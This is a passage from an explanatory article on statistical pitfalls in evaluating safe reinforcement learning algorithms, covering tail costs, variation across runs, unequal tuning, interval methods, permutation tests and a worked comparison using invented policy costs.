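Excluding tasks affects the comparison too. On the 21 tasks that remained, PPO's spread late in training was 23 percentage points wider than TD-MPC's. When Tanaka and Mahmood instead judged each algorithm on all the tasks where that algorithm had cleared the threshold, the gap shrank to 14 points. The order of the four algorithms stayed the same, which makes the conclusion more convincing. In a separate experiment on whether a change to the neural network makes training more consistent, they plotted the change in spread against the change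 in median return, so readers could tell whether the spread had shrunk because the bad runs improved or because all the runs collapsed.

The equivalent for safety is to report return and cost from the same episodes, including the share of episodes that succeed within budget.

### Different rules for different algorithms

A comparison can also go wrong before anyone calculates a percentile. One algorithm may get more training or more careful tuning than the other, or the researcher may report its best result during training but only the other's final result.

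On the Atari 100k benchmark, the score reported for CURL was the highest of ten evaluations during training, while the score for DER came from the end of training, so CURL appeared to be better. When Agarwal and colleagues applied CURL's rule to DER, DER scored far above CURL's reported results. DER also scored higher when they evaluated both agents at the end of training. SUNRISE's reported results used the best of eight configurations for each game. Agarwal and colleagues imitated this by "tuning" a dummy setting in DER that did nothing, and this alone reproduced much of SUNRISE's reported improvement over DER.

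The best of several noisy measurements overstates performance on average, even if the policies measured are equally good. With ten independent measurements whose errors follow a bell curve, the best one is on average about 1.54 standard errors better than the true value. This bias is especially large for tail statistics because their standard errors are large. In the previous example, the policy's worst tenth of episodes averages 140, and a test of 100 episodes had a standard error of about 31. If a researcher tested ten equally unsafe versions of that policy and reported the lowest result, it would average about 93.

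This bias distorts comparisons because it is larger for some algorithms than for others. *BiGym 2.0* (2026), a benchmark in which simulated humanoid robots do household tasks, tested about 20 checkpoints (saved versions) of each policy for 100 episodes each and compared the best checkpoint with the average of the last five. The best checkpoint's success rate was 5.5 percentage points higher for the method DP and 13.6 higher for DEAS, so reporting only the peak would have favored DEAS by about eight points. Some of the gap was real deterioration, as on the task of closing a dishwasher, where DEAS peaked at 97.0% on average and ended at 27.2%.

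Always reporting the final policy isn't obviously correct either. *Best Policy Tracking in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that many implementations return the last policy by default, although performance rises and falls during training and an earlier policy may be better. Choosing a good checkpoint is sensible for someone who plans to deploy a robot, but reporting its performance on the same episodes used to choose it biases the result. *Provably Safe, Yet Scalable Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a better procedure, in which researchers chose one checkpoint per seed using ten episodes and then evaluated it on 1,000. They trained all eight methods with the same ten seeds and reported the safety rate of each method's worst seed. Ten episodes are too few to screen out rare failures reliably, since a policy that violates a constraint in 5% of episodes has a 60% chance of showing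 no violations in ten. The researchers may therefore choose a worse checkpoint, but the larger test can still expose its failures.

Researchers can also select among whole training runs. *Deep Reinforcement Learning that Matters* mentions that some papers report only the best few of their runs. If an algorithm fails in 20% of runs and a researcher keeps the best five of ten, there is a more than 99% chance that the published results contain no failures.

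Results also depend on whether a policy uses average or random actions. In one run on Ant, Tetteh and Fleming recorded a return of 2,715 during training, when the agent was still adding random exploration to its actions. When they tested the final policy with its average action, the return was −628. The policy had trained for another 312,000 steps in between, so the switch to average actions may not explain the whole drop. Random actions might raise cost by pushing a robot into a hazard, or lower it by freeing one that was stuck there.

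Unequal training lengths are common. Tetteh and Fleming state clearly that they trained OQ-SAC for 500,000 steps on HalfCheetah and the algorithms they compared it with for a million. Tanaka and Mahmood trained PPO for ten million steps, SAC for one million and TD-MPC for 500,000. This difference strengthens their result for TD-MPC, which did better with much less training.

CRAX provides a clear example of the effect of tuning. PPO has a setting called the clip, which limits how much one update can change the policy. Tomilin and colleagues used a value of 0.3 from software whose settings had been tuned for robots without safety constraints. They then tried 0.1 on Point Push, with three seeds and 300 million steps for each setting:

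| Algorithm | Reward with clip 0.3 | Reward with clip 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| PPO-Lagrangian | 25.3 | 81.2 |
| PPO-PID | 31.4 | 81.4 |
| P3O | 34.0 | 82.1 |
| FOCOPS, which has no clip | 50.3 | 50.3 |

PPO-PID is a version of PPO-Lagrangian that adjusts its multiplier more smoothly. FOCOPS went from first place to last because of a setting that has nothing to do with safety. Three seeds are few for this task, and PPO-PID with a clip of 0.3 earned only 20.8 in a second experiment with longer training. Still, gains of around 50 are much larger than that variation. In the longer experiment, changing one of FOCOPS's own settings also improved its result, to 71.2. If every algorithm were tuned, the order would probably still reverse, but by a smaller margin.

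Costs on Point Push stayed close to 25, so this result concerns reward. On Reacher Reach, however, the same change of clip reduced P3O's mean cost from 32.2 to 22.1, which turned an unsafe result into a safe one. Tomilin and colleagues did not measure tails, but there is no reason to expect tail costs to be less sensitive to tuning than average costs.

Tetteh and Fleming's comparison has a similar weakness. They chose OQ-SAC's fixed multiplier separately for each task, with values between 20 and 30 for locomotion, but used a multiplier of 5 for WCSAC. On Hopper, WCSAC's worst tenth averaged 180 and OQ-SAC's averaged 1.0. A larger multiplier might have helped WCSAC, although the two methods' multipliers are not directly comparable because they estimate the tail differently.

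Papers being compared may also use different cost limits. Experiments with ORAC, the method from which Tetteh and Fleming adapted OQ-SAC, used episodes of 400 steps and a budget of 10, which permits the same share of unsafe steps as a budget of 25 in 1,000. But the reported results were averages over the worst half and the worst quarter of episodes, which aren't comparable with an average over the worst tenth. Even on identical tasks, a stricter limit changes the trade-off. When Tomilin and colleagues trained PPO-Lagrangian with limits of 15, 25 and 35, tightening the limit from 25 to 15 reduced reward much more than loosening it to 35 increased it.

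A fair comparison fixes the rules for checkpoints, actions, training length, tuning and cost limit in advance and applies them to every algorithm.

### Overlapping intervals and repeated tests

Overlapping error bands don't show that two algorithms perform equally well, though readers often treat them as evidence of it. Two 95% intervals can overlap even when the interval for the difference excludes zero. If that interval includes zero, the experiment may have been too small to detect a difference. In Agarwal and colleagues' experiments, SPR's improvement over DER was not statistically significant with five to 15 runs but became significant with more. They warn that a claim of "no improvement" would have been misleading.

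Treating the lack of a significant difference as evidence of equality is more dangerous when comparing safety. Suppose one algorithm produces unsafe policies in 5% of runs and another in 30%. With five runs of each, Fisher's exact test would detect the difference at the 5% level in only about 2% of experiments. A researcher who made this mistake would almost always miss a sixfold difference in failure rates.

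The more comparisons a researcher makes, the more likely they are to find a difference that doesn't exist. If a test wrongly finds a difference between two identical algorithms 5% of the time, the chance of at least one false difference over eight tasks is 1 − 0.95⁸ = 34%. Comparing three percentiles on each task makes 24 comparisons. The chance would be 71% if these were independent, but percentiles from the same runs tend to agree, so the true figure is between 34% and 71%. *Let's Play Again* (2019) warns that researchers can run into this problem unknowingly when they select which seeds to report.

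With the Bonferroni correction, each of the 24 comparisons would need a p-value of about 0.2% or less to count as significant. Five runs per algorithm cannot achieve this without assumptions about the shape of the distribution. Ten results can be divided into two groups of five in only 252 ways, so the smallest possible two-sided p-value from a test that reshuffles the runs is 2/252, or about 0.8%, even if every policy from one algorithm is safer than every policy from the other. With ten runs per algorithm, the smallest possible p-value is about 0.001%.

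Agarwal and colleagues recommend intervals instead of significance tests, because a yes-or-no result doesn't show the size of the difference and readers often misinterpret it. But highlighting the most favourable of 24 intervals can also mislead readers. It is safer to name one main comparison in advance, report the interval for that difference, and present all other comparisons as exploratory.

### One violation can disprove "never"

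Despite these problems, tail figures from a few runs have some value, because refuting a claim of safety takes much less evidence than establishing one.

One verified episode over budget disproves the claim that a policy never exceeds its budget. This is true however few episodes the researcher ran, and even if another sample might have missed the violation. It is also true if the researcher searched for the worst starting conditions, as long as the claim covers them. Verifying the episode means checking that the policy, budget and cost calculation match those in the claim, and that a simulator fault did not cause the violation.

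The failed OQ-SAC policy on Walker2d had an average cost of 28.3 over its worst ten episodes, so at least one of them exceeded the budget of 25. This disproves any claim that the policy always stays within budget, but the true average over its worst tenth of episodes could still be 25 or lower, because 28.3 is an estimate from ten episodes.

Refuting a claim about a violation rate takes more than one violation. Suppose the claim is that a policy exceeds its budget in at most 1% of episodes. One violation in 100 episodes would be unremarkable, since a policy with a rate of exactly 1% would produce at least one 63% of the time. Five violations would be strong evidence against the claim, because such a policy would produce five or more only 0.3% of the time. This calculation is valid only if the researcher chose the episodes at random.

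A single violation refutes the claim that a policy never exceeds its budget, but it doesn't settle whether that policy is less safe than another. Suppose one policy has one violation in 10,000 random episodes and another has none in 100. The 95% upper limit on the violation rate is 0.05% for the first policy and 3% for the second.

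## How to report tails and variation across runs

No statistic can repair a comparison between methods that were tested differently, so good reporting starts before training.

### The procedure

1. Decide what the result is for, and name the population that goes with it: episodes if someone will deploy one finished policy, or training runs if someone will retrain the algorithm. Otherwise, readers can't tell which decision a percentile supports.

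2. Write down the budget, the tail fraction and one main comparison before seeing any results. A researcher who chooses afterwards can nearly always find a percentile at which the favoured method wins.

3. Match the tail fraction to the number of runs. The worst 5% of 20 runs is a single run. A reasonable rule of thumb is to have at least five outcomes in the tail, so 20 runs support an average over the worst quarter, and 100 episodes of one policy support an average over the worst tenth. With ten runs or fewer, it is better to list the results than to compute a tail statistic over runs.

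4. Give every method the same number of runs and test episodes, the same tuning effort and the same rule for choosing a checkpoint. Tetteh and Fleming (2026), in *Vision–Language Signals in Constrained RL*, a separate paper from their study of tail costs, show how much this matters. They tested whether a model that matches images to text could help a driving agent avoid collisions. On a racing task, their method had a cost above 100 in 8.0% of test episodes. One PPO-Lagrangian baseline had 18.3%, but another, with optimisation settings closer to their own method's, had 2.5%. The second baseline had only two runs, so its figure is imprecise, but the choice of baseline decided which method looked safer. The choice of checkpoint matters too. The second baseline's average training cost was 20.9 in the final round of training, within the budget of 25, and 41.4 over the last ten rounds.

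5. Show every run, and explain any exclusion. In the racing experiment, one of three runs of a method had saved only its untrained starting policy. Including it raised the method's average cost from 21.6 to 117.1. Tetteh and Fleming left it out, which is reasonable because the saved file did not contain a trained policy, and they published both figures.

6. Report return beside cost, from the same episodes, because an idle agent can have the lowest cost. None of the racing policies completed even one of the route's seven stages in 1,000 test episodes. Across six methods, average cost rose almost in step with the distance driven (a correlation of 0.98), so a low cost mostly meant that the car had not gone far.

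7. Attach an interval that suits the statistic. Failed runs are counts and need a binomial interval, while an average over runs needs an interval based on the variation between runs. The highest observed cost needs the number of runs and episodes beside it.

8. Release the return and cost of every test episode, labelled by run and test layout. Readers can then compute a different percentile or apply a stricter budget. Twenty runs of 500 episodes make a file of only 10,000 rows, but regenerating it may be impractical. Pan, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *PowerZooJax*, a set of electricity-grid tasks, note that one earlier grid benchmark needed about 120,000 CPU hours to train and evaluate its baselines. They also complain that such benchmarks often lack records of violations and evaluations, which makes independent checks difficult.

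### How many runs to plan for

A standard formula gives the number of runs per method needed to detect a difference between two averages:

n ≈ 2(z_a + z_b)² s² / D².

D is the smallest difference worth detecting, and s is the standard deviation between training runs. With z_a = 1.96, a two-sided test wrongly finds a difference 5% of the time when none exists, and with z_b = 0.84, it detects a true difference of D 80% of the time. With these values, the formula simplifies to about 15.7 s²/D².

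In an example from training language models in *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, Verma (2026) reports scores with a standard deviation of about five percentage points between runs. He would need 16 runs per method to detect a five-point gain, 44 for a three-point gain, and about 99 for a two-point gain, because halving the gain quadruples the number of runs required.

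Verma warns that s must be the standard deviation across independent runs with different seeds, not across checkpoints of one run or across test questions. He adds that reducing s can take fewer resources than adding runs. In one of his comparisons, a version of the model stored at lower numerical precision had about a third of the standard deviation, which cut the number of runs required from 56 to about seven. That reduction is specific to his setup, but researchers in safe reinforcement learning can often reduce s a little by testing each policy for longer, because part of the measured difference between policies is chance variation in their test episodes.

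Safety comparisons need similar numbers of runs. On the hardest driving task in Tetteh and Fleming's experiments, the share of episodes with a cost above 100 had a standard deviation of about 11 percentage points between runs. Detecting a 12-point difference between two methods would take about 14 runs of each, and detecting a 6-point difference would take about 56.

Comparing how often training fails takes more runs. For two failure rates p₁ and p₂, the term 2s² becomes p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂). Distinguishing a method that fails in 5% of runs from one that fails in 20% requires about 73 runs per method by this formula, and somewhat more with Fisher's exact test.

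A researcher with a fixed amount of computation must also divide it between runs and test episodes. Let r be the cost of a training run in units of one test episode, and let σ_b and σ_w be the standard deviations between and within runs. Minimising the variance formula for nested data at a fixed total cost gives the best number of episodes per run for estimating a mean:

m = (σ_w/σ_b) √r.

A Point robot in Safety Gym trains for the equivalent of 10,000 episodes, so √r is 100. If the standard deviation between policies equals the standard deviation between episodes, 100 test episodes per run is the best choice. If the standard deviation between policies is three times as large, about 33 are enough, and the episodes saved are better used to train more policies.

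Estimating the tail of an individual policy takes more episodes than this. For the worst 1% to contain five outcomes, 500 episodes are needed. When the decision concerns one finished policy, further training runs are irrelevant, and all the computation should go into testing that policy.

### Intervals for failed runs and for whole distributions

Suppose one of 20 training runs produces an unsafe policy. The observed failure rate is 5%, and the exact 95% binomial interval runs from about 0.1% to 25%. If the true failure rate were at the upper end, the probability of one or fewer failures in 20 runs would be 2.5%, and if it were at the lower end, the probability of one or more would be 2.5%. The method assumes only that the runs are independent and makes no assumption about how costs vary.

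A binomial interval needs a threshold, such as the budget. A tolerance interval, which covers a stated share of all possible runs, does not. For safety, its upper end is the important one, and the simplest choice for it is the highest cost among the n runs. With 95% confidence, at least a share

P = 0.05^(1/n)

of all policies have a cost no higher than that. For five runs P is 55%, so nearly half of the algorithm's policies could be worse than the worst of the five. If the researcher wants both a lower and an upper end, the range of the observed values covers 90% of policies with 95% confidence once there are 46 runs, and 95% of policies once there are 93.

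The third tool is a band around the whole distribution. The researcher plots, for each possible cost, the share of policies at or below it. The Dvoretzky–Kiefer–Wolfowitz inequality says that, with 95% confidence, the true curve lies within

ε = √(ln 40 / (2n))

of the observed one at every cost simultaneously. The half-width ε is 0.61 with five runs and 0.14 with 100.

| Runs | 95% interval for the failure rate after one failure | Share of policies covered by the highest cost | Half-width of the band |
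|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.8% to 91% | 37% | 0.78 |
| 5 | 0.5% to 72% | 55% | 0.61 |
| 10 | 0.3% to 45% | 74% | 0.43 |
| 20 | 0.1% to 25% | 86% | 0.30 |
| 100 | 0.03% to 5% | 97% | 0.14 |

Because the band holds for all budgets at once, a reader can choose a budget after seeing the plot and still trust the interval there. But the band is less precise than the binomial interval. If 19 of 20 policies are within budget, the band for the true share runs from 65% to 100%, while the binomial interval runs from 75% to 99.9%. The band also constrains the extreme tail poorly, giving no upper limit on the 95th percentile with fewer than 738 runs.

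The n in these formulas is the number of runs for a claim about the algorithm, and the number of test episodes for a claim about one policy. With 1,000 episodes, the band has a half-width of 0.04.

### Resampling runs, then episodes

For averages and rates, researchers can estimate uncertainty by resampling, as long as they account for episodes being nested within runs. They draw n runs at random with replacement, then m episodes with replacement from each of those runs. The remaining steps are the same as in the ordinary bootstrap.

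Tetteh and Fleming's main driving experiment shows why the runs must come first. They trained ten policies with PPO-Lagrangian and ten with their own method, which adds a reward when the image of the road resembles a description of safe driving. They then tested each policy for 50 episodes in MetaDrive, a driving simulator. The table gives the percentage of episodes in which the cost exceeded 100, which they call the catastrophe rate:

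| Training seed | 42 | 123 | 456 | 789 | 1337 | 2024 | 2718 | 3141 | 4242 | 5555 | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO-Lagrangian | 26 | 22 | 60 | 14 | 34 | 44 | 24 | 26 | 34 | 32 | 31.6 |
| With image reward | 24 | 10 | 18 | 40 | 12 | 24 | 20 | 20 | 20 | 6 | 19.4 |

The difference is −12.2 percentage points. Treating the 500 episodes of each method as independent would give a 95% interval of roughly −18 to −7. Tetteh and Fleming resampled whole runs instead and got −21.8 to −3.2, which is wider because policies trained the same way differ so much.

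They did not resample episodes within runs. A normal approximation suggests that doing so would have widened the interval to about −23 to −1.5. Resampling episodes as well as runs is slightly too cautious for a mean or a rate, because each run's figure already includes the random variation from its test episodes, and resampling them counts that variation again. Some extra caution is useful with few runs, when resampling tends to give intervals that are too narrow. It does not help with the highest cost or an extreme percentile, because resampling fails for those statistics.

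### Paired differences and permutation tests

When two methods share a source of random variation, a researcher can remove much of it by analysing the differences between their paired results. For example, if both methods face the same test layouts, an unusually hard layout raises both costs, and its effect largely cancels in the difference.

Sharing a training seed is less useful, because the same seed may give two algorithms the same initial network, but their experience soon diverges. In the table above, the method with the image reward had a lower catastrophe rate on nine of the ten seeds, but the differences range from −42 to +26, and a 95% t-interval for their average, −25.1 to +0.7, includes zero. Pairing made the result less certain because the two methods did badly on different seeds (the correlation is −0.3, and ten pairs are too few to distinguish that from zero).

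A permutation test measures how unusual the observed difference between two methods would be if the method labels were arbitrary. For unpaired runs, the researcher pools the results, splits them into two groups in every possible way, and counts the splits that give a difference at least as large as the observed one.

Tetteh and Fleming used this test on a component of their method that adjusts the image reward according to how confident the image model is. In the racing task, three runs with the component had final training costs of 23.2, 24.1 and 44.2, an average of 30.5. Three runs without it had costs of 23.4, 43.2 and 53.9, an average of 40.2. There are 20 ways to choose three of the six runs, and six of those choices give an average of 30.5 or less. The one-sided p-value is therefore 6/20, or 30%, so the drop of about a quarter in average cost is weak evidence that the component reduces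 cost.

For paired runs, the researcher calculates the average difference under every possible combination of sign reversals. The ten driving seeds give 1,024 combinations, of which 70 have an average at least as far from zero as the observed 12.2, so the two-sided p-value is 6.8%. An unpaired test of the same 20 policies gives about 3%. Either analysis is defensible, but only the unpaired result is below the usual 5% threshold, so the researcher has to choose the test in advance.

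### When only three runs are affordable

Three runs are too few to show that training is reliable. Even if all three produce safe policies, the one-sided 95% upper confidence limit on the share of runs that produce unsafe ones is 63%.

Three runs per method are too few to settle a comparison between methods, even when the results look clear. In Tetteh and Fleming's three runs per method on MetaDrive's easiest setting, catastrophe rates were 10%, 12% and 20% with PPO-Lagrangian and 20%, 28% and 50% with the image reward. Resampling the runs gives an interval of +5.3 to +35.3 percentage points for the image reward's rate minus PPO-Lagrangian's, which excludes zero. But an exact permutation test of the six rates gives a two-sided p-value of 20%. Tetteh and Fleming acknowledge that a conventional exact test can't find a significant difference with only three seeds. The resampled interval is probably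 too narrow.

A researcher with three runs can still make strong claims about the three resulting policies. Testing each for 1,000 episodes takes little compute, and if a policy stays within its budget in every episode, the 95% upper confidence limit on its violation rate is 0.3%. The researcher might then write: "We trained three policies, and each stayed within budget in all 1,000 test episodes. We don't know how often training produces an unsafe policy." If one of the three is unsafe, the researcher can also say that the algorithm does not always produce safe policies.

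Another option is to use the same computation for 12 runs on one task instead of three runs on each of four. The results then cover only one task, but if all 12 policies are safe, the upper limit on the share of runs that produce an unsafe policy falls to 22%.

### Two reports from 2026

*Provably Safe, Yet Scalable Reinforcement Learning* describes a method in which a safety layer adjusts any action that would leave a backup controller unable to bring the robot to safety. The researchers compared it with seven other approaches on two simulated tasks. In one, a vehicle follows a winding path without leaving its lane, and in the other, a quadrotor performs a loop under a ceiling.

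For each method, the main tables give the share of all 10,000 test episodes (1,000 for each of ten seeds) that were safe, the interquartile mean of the ten per-seed shares, and the largest violation in metres. Reporting the first two together is valuable because they can disagree:

| Task and method | Safe episodes, all seeds | Interquartile mean over seeds |
|---|---|---|
| Lane keeping, SAC-Lagrangian | 30.0% | 16.7% |
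| Quadrotor loop, CPO | 70.0% | 83.3% |

Both rows are consistent with every policy being either always safe or never safe. With ten seeds, a common way to compute the interquartile mean is to drop the two lowest and two highest values and average the other six. If seven CPO policies were always safe and three never were, the overall share would be 70%, and the middle six would contain five safe policies and one unsafe one, giving 83.3%. With three safe SAC-Lagrangian policies and seven unsafe ones, the figures would be 30% and 16.7%. Other combinations could also produce these figures, and a list of the ten shares would have shown which one occurred.

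Reporting the largest violation alongside the share of safe episodes shows how severe failures can be. On the quadrotor task, SAC with a high penalty for unsafe states was safe in 99.9% of episodes, and its largest violation was four millimetres above the ceiling. CPO's largest violation was 2.41 metres. These maxima are comparable because every method had the same number of episodes, but they don't show how severe a typical violation was.

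The tables also report tracking error, which shows when a method is too cautious. In the lane-keeping task, CBF-RL was safe in every episode but had a lateral error of 1.75 metres. The target path was a sine wave with an amplitude of 2.5 metres, so a vehicle driving straight down the middle of the lane would have had about the same error (2.5/√2 ≈ 1.77 metres). The new method was also safe in every episode, with an error of 0.53 metres.

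A score of 100% means different things for different methods. SAC with a high penalty also reached 100% on lane keeping, but the only evidence for that figure is the test, and finding ten safe policies is consistent with up to 26% of its policies being unsafe. A mathematical proof covers every policy the new method produces, provided that the robot's dynamics are known exactly and the other assumptions hold. For that method, the 10,000 episodes mainly check the implementation. They can't test whether the assumptions hold for a real robot, because the simulator satisfies them.

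Tetteh and Fleming's driving paper reports variation between runs better. It lists violation and catastrophe rates for every seed, so readers can redo the analysis, as in the paired calculation above. It also uses two cost thresholds, above 25 and above 100, to separate moderate failures from severe ones.

Tetteh and Fleming's most informative step was to train the same method again. On the hardest setting, a second set of five runs had a catastrophe rate of 27.6%, compared with 19.4% in the first. PPO-Lagrangian's rate was 31.6%, so the reduction would have been 4.0 percentage points instead of 12.2. The two sets do not differ significantly (p = 0.29), and Tetteh and Fleming conclude that the direction of the effect is detectable but its size is imprecise. The paired result makes even the direction look uncertain. In four comparisons of this kind, their method did better once, did worse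 once and made no detectable difference twice.

It also remains unclear whether the policies became safer drivers. With the image reward, 28.6% of episodes on the hardest setting had no cost and a return below 20, compared with 5.2% for PPO-Lagrangian, so some policies may have avoided collisions by hardly moving. The test roads came from the same pool as the training roads, so the results are weak evidence of how the policies would drive on unfamiliar ones. Tetteh and Fleming report no average over the worst episodes and promise to release the evaluation data only once the paper is accepted, so readers can't yet calculate that average themselves.

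### A worked comparison

Suppose a researcher wants to know whether a new method produces fewer unsafe policies than an old one on the Goal task. Before training, the researcher sets the budget at 25, defines an unsafe policy as one whose mean cost exceeds it, and names the share of unsafe policies as the main comparison. Both methods get 20 runs, equal tuning and 500 test episodes for each final policy. These are the invented mean costs of all 40 policies:

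| Method | Mean cost of each policy, in ascending order |
|---|---|
| Old | 12, 13, 14, 15, 15, 16, 17, 17, 18, 18, 19, 19, 20, 21, 22, 24, 40, 60, 90, 130 |
| New | 10, 11, 12, 12, 12, 13, 13, 13, 14, 14, 14, 15, 15, 16, 16, 17, 17, 18, 18, 150 |

A paper could summarize the experiment in one sentence: "The new method cuts the 95th percentile of cost across training runs by 73%, from 92 to 24.6, and brings it within budget."

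The arithmetic is correct under the default rule in NumPy and R, but with 20 runs that rule almost ignores the worst policy. A full table gives a different impression. Brackets contain 95% intervals, and the last column is new minus old:

| Measure | Old method | New method | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe policies (main comparison) | 4 of 20 (6% to 44%) | 1 of 20 (0.1% to 25%) | −15 points (−37 to +7) |
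| Mean cost over policies | 30.0 | 21.0 | −9.0 (−28 to +10) |
| Median policy's cost | 18.5 (16 to 22) | 14 (13 to 16) | −4.5 |
| Average of the worst five policies | 68.8 | 44.0 | −24.8 |
| Worst policy's cost | 130 | 150 | +20 |
| Worst tenth of episodes, median over policies | 95 | 88 | −7 |
| Episodes over budget, median over policies | 22% | 16% | −6 points |
| Mean return | 24.0 | 19.0 | −5.0 (−6.3 to −3.7) |

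The interval for the difference between the proportions of unsafe policies uses Newcombe's method, a standard choice, and the intervals for the medians use order statistics. The interval for the difference in mean cost uses a t-distribution and is only rough because a few very high costs dominate both means. The averages of the worst five policies have no interval because five runs are too few for a reliable one.

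The main comparison is inconclusive. The new method might change the share of unsafe policies by anywhere from a 37-percentage-point reduction to a 7-point increase, and Fisher's exact test gives a p-value of 0.34. The new method's single unsafe policy also had a higher cost than any policy from the old method.

A randomly chosen policy from the new method has a lower cost than one from the old method 79% of the time, counting ties as half, and a rank test gives a p-value of about 0.002. But the new method's return is also about a fifth lower, so its policies may cause less harm partly because they do less. Under both methods, a typical policy's worst tenth of episodes averages more than three times the cost limit.

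The researcher could fairly write: "The new method usually produces policies with a somewhat lower mean cost and a lower return than the old method. We can't tell whether it produces fewer unsafe policies. Four of the old method's 20 policies were unsafe, compared with one of the new method's 20, and that one had the highest cost in the experiment." If the true failure rates are 5% and 20%, the researcher would need at least 73 runs of each method to confirm the difference.
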